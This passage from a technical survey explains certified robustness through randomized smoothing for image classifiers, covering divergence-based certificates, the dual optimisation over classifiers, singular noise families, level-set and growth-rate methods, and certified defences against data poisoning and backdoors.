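This is the privacy inequality of Lecuyer and colleagues, with e^β replaced by κ and γ replaced by ε, the smallest value for which the inequality holds.

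For any given shift, one order κ makes the bound exact. The region that maximises P_v(U) − κP₀(U) consists of the points with a likelihood ratio above κ. The worst region in the Neyman–Pearson lemma has the same form, and the two coincide when κ equals the likelihood ratio at the worst region's boundary. For Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.9 and a shift of 1.28σ, that ratio is 2.27 and ε is 0.273. The bound is then 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.5, so the radius is the exact 1.28σ. A defender who doesn't know the right order can compute the bound for many values of κ and keep the lowest. If the runner-up has its own bound, Dvijotham and colleagues show that two orders are enough, one for the top class's loss and one for the runner-up's gain. The Lagrangian dual of an optimisation over all classifiers gives the same quantity.

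The exact certificates for Laplace and uniform noise are also special cases:

| Noise and attack | Order κ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, L1 shift of size r | e^(r/λ) | 0 |
| Uniform on a cube with overlap O | 1 | 1 − O |
| Gaussian, L2 shift of 1.28σ, ρ = 0.9 | 2.27 | 0.273 |

Li and colleagues had already found the exact Laplace radius by taking the Rényi order to infinity. For uniform noise, total variation alone is enough to give the exact radius.

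A divergence poorly matched to the noise can reduce the certified radius much more than in the Gaussian case. With Laplace noise and ρ = 0.9, the KL divergence certifies an L1 radius of 1.21λ, while the exact radius is 1.61λ. With uniform noise it certifies nothing, because any shift moves part of the cube outside the original noise's support, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

### Votes and scores

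Dvijotham and colleagues call the three-number problem "information-limited" because it uses only the class probabilities. In their "full-information" setting, the certificate uses the distribution of a score over the noisy copies. The score could be the margin m, which is the confidence the base classifier gives to the predicted class minus the confidence it gives to a rival. The smoothed classifier then averages confidences instead of counting votes, and its prediction is safe as long as the average margin stays positive.

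The attacker now assigns a weight w ≥ 0 to each noisy copy of x. The weights must average 1 and satisfy E₀[f(w)] ≤ τ, and the attacker tries to make the weighted average E₀[wm] negative. A Lagrange multiplier for each of the two constraints turns this into a maximisation over two numbers. For the KL divergence, one of them drops out, and the prediction is safe if

−log E₀[exp(−sm)] > τ for some s > 0.

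The defender can estimate this average by sampling, with the usual confidence bound. If the margin is always 1 or −1, the best s gives −½ log(4ρ(1 − ρ)) again, so using the scores does not improve the certificate.

Margins help when the base classifier is unsure about its mistakes. Suppose the margin is 1 on 90% of noisy copies and −0.5 on the other 10%. The best s is 1.93, which makes the average of exp(−sm) 0.39 and certifies a radius of 1.37σ. This is larger than the exact radius for votes, 1.28σ, even though the KL divergence gives a loose bound. The attacker has to raise the probability of the misclassified copies to 2/3 to bring the average margin to zero, but only to 1/2 to overturn a vote. The radius is larger because the certificate uses more information than ρ alone, and later certificates use more than one probability for the same reason.

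Dvijotham and colleagues tested the framework on several image classification tasks and one audio task. They report that it improved on earlier methods in either computation time or certified robustness.

### Finding the worst shift

The first step is easy for Gaussian noise because only the L2 length of the shift matters. An L-infinity attack of size r, for example, has L2 length at most r√d. The step can be much harder when the noise and the attack are based on different norms.

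With Laplace noise of scale λ and an attacker whose L2 budget is also λ, changing a single pixel value by λ gives a total variation of 0.39 and a KL divergence of 0.37. Spreading the same L2 length evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives 0.38 and 0.50. Which attack is worse depends on the divergence, so the defender needs a separate search for each one, over shifts in thousands of dimensions.

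Yang and colleagues instead compute the growth function from the geometry of the noise, and their level set method is as tight as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Their approach is better when the noise has a simple shape. Later work uses divergences because a defender can bound them for each part of a complicated random process and then combine the bounds. If a process adds independent noise to several parts of the data, the Rényi divergences of the parts add up. If it first picks one of many noise distributions at random, with the same probabilities before and after the attack, the overall f-divergence is at most the average of the f-divergences for the possible picks. Any further processing cannot increase the divergence.

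*CRFL* uses the last property to protect federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and some may submit corrupted updates. After each round, the server clips the model's parameters to a maximum L2 norm and adds Gaussian noise. Once the attack has ended, each clean round reduces the bound on the KL divergence between the attacked model and the model that training would have produced without the attack. If the clipping norm equals the noise's standard deviation, each round multiplies the bound by 0.68, so 2% of it remains after ten rounds. The proof requires a convex training loss, and the experiments cover only logistic regression.

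### Training on poisoned data

Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, from October 2026, extends the idea to attackers who can corrupt some of the training examples and, in a backdoor attack, also the test image. The defender trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data with noise added, and takes a vote. The base classifier is now the entire procedure of training a model and applying it to the test image.

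Here the likelihood ratio is intractable. If each model trains on k examples drawn with replacement from n, the noisy training set follows a mixture of nᵏ distributions, one for every possible draw. To bound the divergence, Rose and Oprea match each draw from the clean data with the same draw from the corrupted data. For Gaussian noise, the divergence between a matched pair depends only on the number s of corrupted examples in the draw. If each corrupted example moves at most r in L2 distance, the whole sample moves at most r√s. The defender only has to average k + 1 divergences, weighted by the probability of each s.

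Suppose 1% of the training examples are corrupted, each by an L2 distance of at most σ, and each model trains on 100 examples. The test image is untouched. A draw contains no corrupted example with probability 0.37, one with probability 0.37 and two with probability 0.18. The corresponding total variations are 0, 0.38 and 0.52, and the average over all s is 0.29. The prediction is safe by total variation alone if ρ is above 0.79. Sampling without added noise would certify nothing here, because 63% of the models would train on at least one corrupted example, and the defender would have to assume that all of them could change their votes.

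Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They certified predictions against L1, L2 and L-infinity corruption of the training images, using Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Nobody had done this before in combination with sampling. On MNIST, uniform noise was competitive only against L1 corruption of less than about 1.2% of the examples. Laplace noise slightly beat Gaussian noise, but only against L1 corruption of at least 1.5% of the examples.

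Sampling helped a lot against backdoor attacks on a two-digit version of MNIST. An earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the full training set gave no useful certificates once more than 0.5% of the examples were corrupted, while the new method kept over 45% certified accuracy at 2%. Adding noise to the sampled images helped only against small changes. On MNIST, when the attacker could change each image by an L2 distance of 2, the results were almost the same as for sampling without noise.

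Rose and Oprea needed a special treatment for Laplace noise against L2 corruption, and could only bound the worst shift loosely for uniform noise. Composition therefore makes the overall problem manageable, but it still requires finding the worst shift.

### Noise with some copies filtered out

Divergences can also certify a smoothed classifier that discards some noisy copies of the input. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study classifiers that check each Gaussian copy against a fixed rule, such as a minimum confidence, and count votes only among the copies that pass.

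Putting the share of surviving votes into the Gaussian formula can give a false certificate. If one noisy copy in ten survives the filter and 90% of the survivors vote "panda", only 9% of all noisy copies both survive and vote "panda". The formula applies to probabilities of fixed regions, like that 9%, but the 90% is a ratio whose denominator, the survival rate, changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues prove that without further knowledge of the filter, the surviving vote shares cannot guarantee any radius, however one-sided the vote. The usual formula remains valid if the region of surviving points is convex.

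A safe alternative is to use, for each label, the joint probability that a sample passes the filter and receives that label. These are probabilities of fixed regions, so the Gaussian formula with a runner-up class holds for them. However, the radius may be small because the filter removes most of the probability.

The Rényi bound can recover some of the loss. Khilji and colleagues show that the divergence between the filtered noise at two centres depends on the variance of the copies that survive the filter. If that variance is at most σ² in every direction and at every centre, the divergence is no larger than for ordinary Gaussian noise, and Li and colleagues' certificate applies directly to the vote shares among the surviving copies.

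They give an example in the plane with σ = 1. The filter keeps a point only if its vertical coordinate lies between −1 and −0.9 or between 0.9 and 1, and the label depends on which band it is in. The input lies 0.1 below the midline, where the prediction changes. About 5% of noisy copies survive, and 55% of those are in the lower band. All surviving vertical coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so their variance is at most 1, and the filter does not affect the horizontal direction. The radii are:

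| Method | Radius |
|---|---|
| Joint probabilities | 0.041 |
| KL divergence | 0.095 |
| True distance to the change | 0.100 |
| Usual formula on surviving votes | 0.119 |

The KL divergence is less precise than the exact Gaussian comparison, but it still holds after the filter, and the exact comparison does not.

Khilji and colleagues tested a learned classifier with a similar two-band filter on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. At L2 radius 0.2, the Rényi bound certified 892 images correctly and the joint probabilities certified 725. At radius 0.5, the counts were 381 and 0. Smoothing without a filter did better at both radii, with 948 images at 0.2 and 529 at 0.5.

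They also examined a published defence that keeps only noisy copies on which the base classifier is more than 90% confident. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the usual formula gave 60% certified accuracy for this defence, compared with 32% for a valid certificate and 39% for smoothing without the filter. They searched 128 images and confirmed 12 cases in which the prediction changed inside the radius given by the usual formula.

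## 2020: certification as an optimisation over all classifiers, and noise concentrated near the image

The Neyman–Pearson proof starts from a candidate for the worst base classifier and shows that no other is worse. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Dinghuai Zhang, Mao Ye and colleagues instead posed finding that classifier as an optimisation problem over all possible classifiers, and used the solution to certify noise for which the certified radius has no simple formula. They concluded that Gaussian noise is not the best choice even against L2 attacks, because almost none of it falls near the image. Yang and colleagues, working at the same time, found no advantage in concentrating noise near the image, and neither did a larger test in 2024.

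### The problem and its dual

Write π₀ for the density of noisy copies of x and π_v for that of noisy copies of x + v. Let h(z) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that a classifier returns the predicted class at the point z. For the worst classifier, the attacker has to

minimise ∫ h π_v over all functions h with values in [0, 1], subject to ∫ h π₀ = ρ.

If the minimum is above 1/2 for every allowed v, the prediction is safe. An ordinary classifier has h equal to 0 or 1 everywhere, but allowing values in between makes the problem convex and also covers base classifiers that return a confidence.

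The problem has one unknown for every point in space, but a single constraint ties them together. Lagrange's method moves that constraint into the objective with a multiplier κ ≥ 0:

∫ h π_v + κ(ρ − ∫ h π₀) = κρ − ∫ h (κπ₀ − π_v).

For any h that satisfies the constraint, the added term is zero and the expression equals the shifted vote. Minimising over all h, including those that violate the constraint, gives a value no higher than the minimum over those that satisfy it. Every κ therefore gives a lower bound on the shifted vote.

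The minimisation is now easy because each point contributes separately. Where κπ₀ exceeds π_v, the smallest value comes from h = 1, and elsewhere it comes from h = 0. The worst classifier thus keeps the predicted class wherever the likelihood ratio is below κ, which is the Neyman–Pearson region again. Substituting this rule gives

shifted vote ≥ κρ − ∫ (κπ₀ − π_v)₊,

where (a)₊ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The defender chooses the κ that makes the right-hand side largest. With Gaussian noise, ρ = 0.9 and a shift of one σ, κ = 1 gives 0.52, κ = 2.18 gives 0.61 and κ = 4 gives 0.53. All three are valid, and 0.61 is the exact worst case.

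To see why the best κ leaves no gap, we can plot each function h as a point, with its unshifted vote on the horizontal axis and its shifted vote on the vertical axis. Mixing two functions gives a point on the line between their points, so the points fill a convex region. The answer to the original problem is the height of the region's lowest point at horizontal position ρ. Because the region is convex, a straight line touches it there from below, and the slope of that line is the best κ.

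This argument is for a single shift v. When the attacker can choose v, the dual must use one κ for all shifts, which could make the bound too low. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound stays exact if the same shift is the worst for every κ, and their certificates rely on this.

The integral equals κ − 1 + ε, where ε is the hockey-stick divergence of order κ, so the bound becomes 1 − (κ(1 − ρ) + ε). Here κ(1 − ρ) + ε is the earlier limit on the other classes' share of the vote. For a given noise and shift, the dual and the best hockey-stick certificate are therefore the same.

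The known L2 radius for Gaussian noise and L1 radius for Laplace noise both follow. For Gaussian noise and a shift of L2 length r, the best multiplier is exp(rΦ⁻¹(ρ)/σ − r²/(2σ²)) and the bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − r/σ), which reaches 1/2 at r = σΦ⁻¹(ρ). For Laplace noise and a shift of L1 length r, κ = e^(r/λ) again makes ε zero, and the bound reaches 1/2 at the exact L1 radius.

A defender who knows that the base classifier belongs to a smaller set of functions could get a better certificate by minimising over that set alone. Zhang and colleagues use the full set, so their certificate depends on the base classifier only through ρ.

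### The thin shell

Zhang and colleagues interpret the two terms of the dual as accuracy and robustness. The first term, κρ, is large when the base classifier correctly classifies most noisy copies of the image, and the second, the integral, is small when the shifted and unshifted noise overlap heavily. In their view, good noise should be concentrated near the image to keep ρ high and have long tails to keep the overlap large.

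Gaussian noise in high dimension does not stay close to the image, even though its density is highest there. A sphere of radius r has an area proportional to r^(d−1), so the length of a noise vector has density proportional to

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/(2σ²)).

The first factor leaves almost no probability near zero. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, about 95% of noise vectors have lengths between 27.0 and 28.4, so most noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the image. Laplace noise is also concentrated in the L1 norm, with about 95% of its lengths within 3.5% of the average.

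Reducing σ brings the shell closer but also makes it thinner in the same proportion. Zhang and colleagues wanted to control the two separately, so they multiplied the density by a negative power of the length:

π₀(z) ∝ ‖z‖₂^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2s²)) for L2 attacks,

π₀(z) ∝ ‖z‖₁^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₁/λ) for L1 attacks.

The new factor becomes infinite at the origin and cancels k of the d − 1 powers of r. In the L2 version, the lengths of the noise vectors then have the same distribution as those of Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in d − k dimensions. For example, in 100 dimensions with σ = 1, Gaussian lengths average about 10 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Halving σ reduces these to 5 and 0.35. Keeping the scale at 1 and setting k = 75 also reduces the average to about 5, but the standard deviation stays at 0.70.

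### Noise for L-infinity attacks

An L-infinity attack of size r on a d-dimensional input can have L2 length r√d, so certifying L-infinity radius r with noise that is the same in every direction is equivalent to certifying L2 radius r√d. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity radius of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.87.

Zhang and colleagues tried two alternatives. One replaces the L2 norm with the L-infinity norm throughout. The other mixes the two:

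π₀(z) ∝ ‖z‖∞^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2s²)).

Among vectors of the same L2 length, the mixed density is highest for those whose largest coordinate is small. These vectors point towards the corners of the L-infinity ball, as does the worst attack, so the mixed density is meant to put more noise along the attack's path and increase the overlap.

They compared the families on a toy classifier in five dimensions that accepts points within 0.65 of the origin. The mixed-norm noise had the best trade-off between the two terms of the dual, and the pure L-infinity noise had the worst. They also proved that the pure L-infinity noise fails in high dimension. If the noise's largest coordinate stays in a fixed range, comparable to the size of the attack, the overlap between shifted and unshifted noise shrinks exponentially with the dimension d.

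The geometric argument for the mixed version is weaker than it looks, because the mixed noise can point towards the corners more often without being any wider in those directions. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the others are, so the cross terms in (z₁ + … + z_d)²/d average to zero. The mean squared noise along the diagonal is therefore σ², the same as for Gaussian noise with the same noise level.

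### The worst shift and the sampled certificate

To use the dual, the defender needs the shift that makes the integral largest. Zhang and colleagues find it with a reflection argument. When v₁ > 0, each point beyond the plane z₁ = v₁ has a mirror image on the near side. Both points are equally far from v, so π_v is the same at both. The mirror image is closer to the origin, so π₀ is at least as high there. Therefore, if κπ₀ exceeds π_v at the far point, it also exceeds π_v at the mirror image.

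When v₁ increases slightly, the shifted density rises at the far point and falls by the same amount at its mirror image. The rise lowers the integral and the fall raises it. Every decrease in the integral has a matching increase, so increasing the size of any coordinate of v can never reduce the integral.

Against L-infinity attacks, the worst shift is therefore the corner (r, …, r). For the L2 family, only the length of the shift matters, so (r, 0, …, 0) is as bad as any other shift of length r. For the L1 family, a second reflection argument shows that the attacker does best to put the whole shift on one coordinate.

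The integral still has no closed form, but it is an average over unshifted noise, E₀[(κ − w(z))₊], where w is the likelihood ratio. For each radius to be tested, the practical procedure is:

1. Try a grid of values for κ with small samples and keep the best one.
2. Draw fresh noisy copies and compute a lower confidence bound on ρ.
3. Draw more noise vectors, estimate the average and add a margin for sampling error.
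4. Certify the radius if κρ minus the enlarged estimate is at least 1/2.

Since the quantity in step 3 lies between 0 and κ, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of κ√(log(2/α)/(2N)) for N samples. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.0062κ. Near the exact Gaussian radius at ρ = 0.9, κ is 2.27 and the margin reduces the radius by about 0.035σ. At ρ = 0.99, κ is about 15 and the margin grows to 0.09, a large share of the vote. Shrinking the margin with more samples takes little compute, because step 3 never runs the neural network.

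### Reported gains

Zhang and colleagues reused networks that others had trained with Gaussian or Laplace noise and changed only the noise at certification. For the L2 tests they set k to 500 on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Norm and radius | Gaussian noise | New noise |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 60% | 61% |
| L2, 0.5 | 43% | 46% |
| L2, 1.0 | 23% | 25% |
| L2, 2.0 | 10% | 11% |
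| L-infinity, 2/255 | 58% | 60% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 42% | 47% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 25% | 32% |
| L-infinity, 12/255 | 13% | 17% |

On ImageNet, the L2 gains were one or two percentage points. Against L1 attacks of radius 1, the new noise certified 34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 30% for Laplace noise, and 42% on ImageNet, compared with 41%.

Neither the mixed-norm noise nor the Gaussian gave L-infinity results on ImageNet that Zhang and colleagues considered non-trivial. The Gaussian L2 certificates do imply a small L-infinity guarantee, since Gaussian noise certified 29% of ImageNet images at L2 radius 1.5 in the same experiments, and that radius covers changing every pixel value by just under one brightness level. Several proofs from the same year explain why L-infinity radii shrink as the dimension grows.

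One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* questioned whether L2 gains of about one point were statistically significant. Another pointed to stronger L-infinity results. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit in a network can take, had already certified about 32% at 8/255, and another result reached about 63% at 2/255. A third reviewer noted that uniform noise did much better against L1 attacks, and asked why the paper conflicted with Yang and colleagues over L2.

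### Conflicting evidence on the singularity

Yang and colleagues computed exact radii for the same L2 family at a fixed noise level and found that a singularity at the origin only reduces the radius for a given ρ. They saw no evidence for what they called the "soap-bubble hypothesis", after an earlier title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. They also trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each noise at seven levels from 0.15 to 1.5. With tuned exponents, the singular noise matched the Gaussian in certified accuracy but did not beat it.

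Both groups matched the amount of noise, and this matters more for the singular family than one would expect from the thin-shell argument. Zhang and colleagues raised the scale s by a factor of √((d − 1)/(d − 1 − k)) to keep the average length equal to the Gaussian's. This moved the shell back out to where the Gaussian's is, so the noise in the experiments was no closer to the image on average. On CIFAR-10 with k = 500 and σ = 0.5, about 95% of the noise vectors have lengths between 27.0 and 28.5, compared with 27.0 to 28.4 for the Gaussian, and the shell is only 9% thicker.

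Such a small difference has almost no effect on the certificate. At ρ = 0.9, the exact radius is still 1.28σ to two decimal places, so any gain has to come from a higher ρ. The two noises have the same distribution of directions and differ only in length, which limits the change in ρ to 4.3 percentage points for any base classifier. ρ would barely change for a network that performs about equally well at all lengths in this narrow range. The shape of the noise alone therefore seems unlikely to add three points of certified accuracy.

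The choice of k may account for some of the gain. In a comparison of five values on CIFAR-10, k = 500 was best or tied for best at seven of nine radii, and the main L2 results use that value. With k = 2,000, certified accuracy was 56% at radius 0.25, compared with 60% for the Gaussian, and 15% at radius 1.75, compared with 12%. A larger noise level also lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones, although the rescaling should have ruled out a difference in noise level. The cause of the reported gains remains unclear.

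Reusing Gaussian-trained networks is an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues tested this separately at σ = 0.5 and found that each network was most accurate on the noise it was trained on. They had considered that noise with more mass near the image might make the noisy images easier for a network to classify, but switching to it did not help.

### Later tests with a much stronger singularity

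A larger test came from Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*. They varied both the singularity and the exponent η in densities of the form

‖z‖₂^(−k) exp(−c‖z‖₂^η),

with c chosen to keep the noise level fixed. Without the singularity, η hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, values from 1 to 8 all certified 42.6% at L2 radius 0.5 and between 21.5% and 21.6% at radius 1. They also derived an approximate formula for the radius in high dimension. It does not contain η, and it converges to the Gaussian formula as d grows. The reason is that all these distributions lie in a thin shell of the same radius.

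With the singularity, they used k = 3,060 on CIFAR-10, close to the limit of 3,072 beyond which the density no longer has a finite total. The shell then disappears, and the length of a noise vector varies widely from draw to draw. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a share of its average, followed by certified accuracy at three L2 radii:

| Noise | Variation in length | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
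|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.3% | 42.6% | 21.5% | 6.8% |
| Singular, η = 8 | 12% | 42.5% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Singular, η = 2 | 21% | 42.4% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
| Singular, η = 0.25 | 60% | 37.6% | 16.5% | 0.1% |

The further the noise departs from a thin shell, the less it certifies. On ImageNet at radius 1, the singular noise with η = 2 certified 35.2% and the Gaussian 38.0%, even though the base classifiers had been trained on that singular noise, which gave it an advantage. Shu and colleagues, who trained the classifiers, suggest that Gaussian performance is an upper limit for the singular family.

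Part of the loss comes from the certificate itself. Along the direction of the attack, a noise vector of length L behaves like Gaussian noise with standard deviation L/√d. When lengths vary, the worst base classifier can exploit the short vectors, where the same perturbation is larger relative to the noise. With k = 3,060 and η = 2, this effect lowers the radius at ρ = 0.9 from 1.28σ to about 1.21σ.

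The certified accuracies in the table use a second measured probability as well as ρ, but Shu and colleagues report that the choice of noise has a similar effect with ρ alone. The second probability was the reason for using such a strong singularity. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adopted this family because it avoids the thin shell. They proved that the second probability can then certify an L2 radius that grows with √d if the base classifier is right on essentially every noisy copy within a certain distance of the image, a condition that real networks do not fully meet.

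## 2020: computing radii from the level sets and the growth rate of the noise

For noise that has no simple formula, Zhang and colleagues estimated the worst case from samples. In the same year, Yang and colleagues found two ways to compute it directly, so the defender needs samples only to estimate ρ. Their level set method slices the noise density by height and gives exact radii for noise with enough symmetry. Their differential method bounds how fast the other classes can gain votes as the input moves. It covers more distributions and often gives a formula short enough to use by hand.

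### The growth function

Both methods work with the growth function, defined for any probability p and shift v:

G(p, v) = the largest P_v(U) over all regions U with P₀(U) = p.

The worst region includes the points with the highest likelihood ratios first, so G rises with p at a decreasing rate. With Gaussian noise and a shift of one σ, a region's probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.39, or from 0.5 to 0.84.

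Because G rises with p, it equals 1/2 at a single value of p for each shift, and the defender only has to check that 1 − ρ is below that value.

### Slicing the density by height

The superlevel set L_t contains every point where the noise density q is at least t, and its boundary ∂L_t is the contour of q at height t. For Gaussian noise, the superlevel sets are balls that shrink as t rises.

The thin layer between the contours of q at heights t and t + dt has thickness dt/‖∇q(z)‖₂ at a point z, since contours lie closer together where q is steeper. The probability of any region is therefore an integral over contours, with weight t/‖∇q(z)‖₂ on each piece of a contour inside the region.

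This helps because the worst region is easy to describe on a single contour. It contains the points where q(z − v) ≥ κq(z). On the contour at height t, q(z) equals t, so the condition becomes q(z − v) ≥ κt. In other words, z must lie in the superlevel set L_κt after that set has moved by v. The unshifted probability of the worst region N is then

P₀(N) = ∫₀^∞ ∫ t/‖∇q(z)‖₂ dz dt,

where the inner integral runs over the part of ∂L_t inside L_κt + v. The shifted probability P_v(N) has the same form, but its inner integral runs over the part of ∂L_t outside L_(t/κ) − v.

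If the density depends only on the L2 length of z, every contour is a sphere and every superlevel set is a ball. The part of a sphere inside a shifted ball is a cap. Let h be the coordinate of z along the attack. A point on the sphere of radius r lies within distance s of v when

h ≥ (r² + ‖v‖₂² − s²)/(2‖v‖₂).

The share of a sphere above a given height is a value of the beta distribution function, which standard software computes quickly. The calculation in thousands of dimensions therefore reduces to an average over the length r.

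For Gaussian noise, s² = r² − 2σ² log κ. The r² cancels, so the cap on every sphere starts at the same height, h = ‖v‖₂/2 + σ² log κ/‖v‖₂. Together, the caps form the familiar half-space. For density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), s = r − λ log κ, so the starting height changes with r. The caps then form the region with a hyperboloid boundary, whose probability is hard to compute directly.

### The table of radii

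The method produces a table instead of a formula:

1. Choose a grid of radii r₁ < r₂ < … < r_N.
2. For each rᵢ, set v = (rᵢ, 0, …, 0) and find the κ at which the worst region's shifted probability is 1/2. A binary search works because raising κ shrinks the region.
3. Compute the region's unshifted probability pᵢ and store it next to rᵢ. This is the break-even value for that shift.
4. To certify an image, estimate ρ and return the largest rᵢ for which pᵢ exceeds 1 − ρ.

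For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 have break-even values of 0.31, 0.16 and 0.07. An image with ρ = 0.9 has 1 − ρ = 0.1, which is between 0.07 and 0.16, so this coarse table certifies a radius of 1.0. A finer table comes closer to the exact radius of 1.28. The table depends only on the noise and the dimension, so the defender computes it once. Yang and colleagues released code that includes stored tables.

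The method needs noise whose level sets are spheres, cubes or similarly regular shapes, because the defender must measure how a level set intersects a shifted superlevel set. The table also covers only one direction of attack, which is enough for an exact radius when the noise is spherical and the attack is measured in L2.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to two families of spherical noise. The first has densities proportional to ‖z/λ‖₂^(−j) exp(−‖z/λ‖₂^k) and includes the singular L2 noise of Zhang and colleagues. The second has power-law tails.

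### The growth rate

The differential method asks how fast a region can gain probability when the noise starts to move. Write Γ(p) for the highest such rate:

Γ(p) is the largest rate at which P_ru(U) increases with r at r = 0, over all regions U with P₀(U) = p and all directions u with ‖u‖ = 1.

The norm here is the attacker's. The certified radius is at least

R = ∫ dp/Γ(p), with p running from 1 − ρ to 1/2.

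To prove this, let the input move in a straight line, and let p(s) be the total probability of the other classes after a distance s. Then p(0) = 1 − ρ. At distance s, the other classes occupy a region with probability p(s) under the noise centred at that point. The noise has the same shape everywhere, so the region's probability cannot grow faster than Γ(p(s)). Raising the probability from p to p + dp therefore takes a distance of at least dp/Γ(p). Adding these distances from p = 1 − ρ to p = 1/2 gives R.

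Computing Γ requires a small-shift version of the Neyman–Pearson argument. Let ψ = −log q. For a tiny shift ru, the likelihood ratio at z is about 1 + r(u·∇ψ(z)), where u·∇ψ(z) is the slope of ψ at z along u. The fastest-growing region of probability p consists of the points with the highest slope, and Γ(p) is p times the average slope over that region.

The search over directions also becomes easier, because the rate of gain for a fixed region is linear in the direction u. Every L1 shift is a weighted average of single-coordinate shifts, so its rate is at most the highest rate among them. The defender therefore needs to check only single-coordinate shifts against L1 attacks and only the corners (±1, …, ±1) against L-infinity attacks. Symmetry usually reduces these to one case for each norm.

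The L2 ball has no corners, so this shortcut does not work for L2 attacks. As a result, all the guarantees that Yang and colleagues list for L2 attacks use spherical noise. Their guarantees for noise based on the L1 or L-infinity norm cover only L1 and L-infinity attacks.

### Two checks against exact radii

For Gaussian noise, ψ(z) = ‖z‖₂²/(2σ²) and the slope is u·z/σ². The fastest-growing region is again a half-space, u·z ≥ σc with c = Φ⁻¹(1 − p). Averaging the slope over it gives

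Γ(p) = φ(c)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The rate is 0.18/σ at p = 0.1 and 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, so the other classes can speed up as they approach a majority.

To integrate, replace p by c. Since p = 1 − Φ(c), a small change dp equals −φ(c)dc, and the density cancels:

R = σ ∫ dc, with c running from 0 to Φ⁻¹(ρ), which gives σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

This is the exact radius. Yang and colleagues describe their method as generalising the smoothness proof by Salman and colleagues, which is the same calculation for Gaussian noise.

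The calculation for Laplace noise against L1 is even shorter. For a shift in one coordinate, the slope is 1/λ on one side of zero and −1/λ on the other. For p up to 1/2, the region can lie entirely on the side where the slope is 1/λ, so Γ(p) = p/λ. The probability of the other classes can then grow exponentially with the size of the shift, and the integral gives the exact radius −λ log(2(1 − ρ)).

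### A density with cubes for level sets

The density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) was one of the cases where the exact worst region broke into many pieces. For this density, the differential method derives the radius against L1 attacks in only a few lines.

Here ψ(z) is the largest absolute coordinate of z, divided by λ. A small change in any other coordinate leaves ψ unchanged. Let the attacker shift the first coordinate upwards. The slope then takes three values:

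- 1/λ where the first coordinate is the largest in absolute value and positive, which has probability 1/(2d).
- −1/λ where it is the largest and negative, also with probability 1/(2d).
- 0 everywhere else.

Each level set is a d-dimensional cube with 2d faces. A shift along one axis adds probability only behind the leading face and removes it only behind the opposite one.

The other classes first take all the points with slope 1/λ. If p is at least 1/(2d), they have probability left over, and they place it where the slope is 0. That leftover neither gains nor loses. For every p from 1/(2d) to 1/2, the rate is therefore constant:

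Γ(p) = 1/(2dλ).

Integrating a constant gives

R = 2dλ(ρ − 1/2).

This holds for ρ up to 1 − 1/(2d), which is 0.99984 on CIFAR-10. Above that, the other classes start with less probability than the leading face can hold, so their probability at first grows exponentially, as with Laplace noise. The radius becomes λ(d − 1) + λ log(1/(2d(1 − ρ))). This radius has no upper limit as ρ approaches 1, but sampling keeps the logarithmic term negligible. With a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples, the term adds 0.86λ to a radius of 3,071λ.

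The formula contains a factor of d, but at a fixed noise level λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, so larger images do not get larger radii. On CIFAR-10 the formula gives 3.462σ(ρ − 1/2), while uniform noise on a cube gives 3.464σ(ρ − 1/2). The two are close because the largest coordinate of the exponential noise varies by only about 2% from draw to draw, so nearly all of the noise lies close to the surface of one cube, as it does for uniform noise.

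### Independent coordinates

The differential method also proves the L1 radius given earlier for noise whose coordinates are independent draws from a symmetric density q₁ with a concave logarithm. The slope for a shift in one coordinate never decreases along that coordinate, so the fastest-growing region is everything beyond some point a, where a coordinate exceeds a with probability p. The slope times the density is −q₁′, and its integral beyond a is q₁(a). Hence Γ(p) = q₁(a). The density cancels in the integral as it did for the Gaussian, which leaves

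R = CDF⁻¹(ρ)

against L1 attacks, where CDF is the distribution function of one coordinate.

The radius is tight because the fastest-growing region stays the same throughout the attack, so a single base classifier can lose votes at the highest possible rate at every step.

Deriving the radius for a new noise now takes one line. Logistic noise, for example, has distribution function 1/(1 + e^(−z/λ)), so its L1 radius is λ log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.9 this is 1.21σ, between the Laplace and Gaussian values.

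If the noise is heavy-tailed, with log q₁ convex on each side of zero, the slope is highest just above zero and falls off further out. The fastest-growing region is now a slab directly ahead of the input, from 0 to the point b at which the slab has probability p. It grows at rate Γ(p) = q₁(0) − q₁(b). The bound may be loose because the worst slab moves with the input, while a real base classifier's regions stay fixed.

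For a density proportional to (1 + |z|/λ)^(−4) in each coordinate and ρ = 0.9, the differential method certifies an L1 radius of 0.45λ. An exact calculation shows that an attack on a single coordinate needs a shift of 0.60λ. Either the bound is loose or an attack spread over several coordinates needs a smaller total shift.

### How the two methods compare

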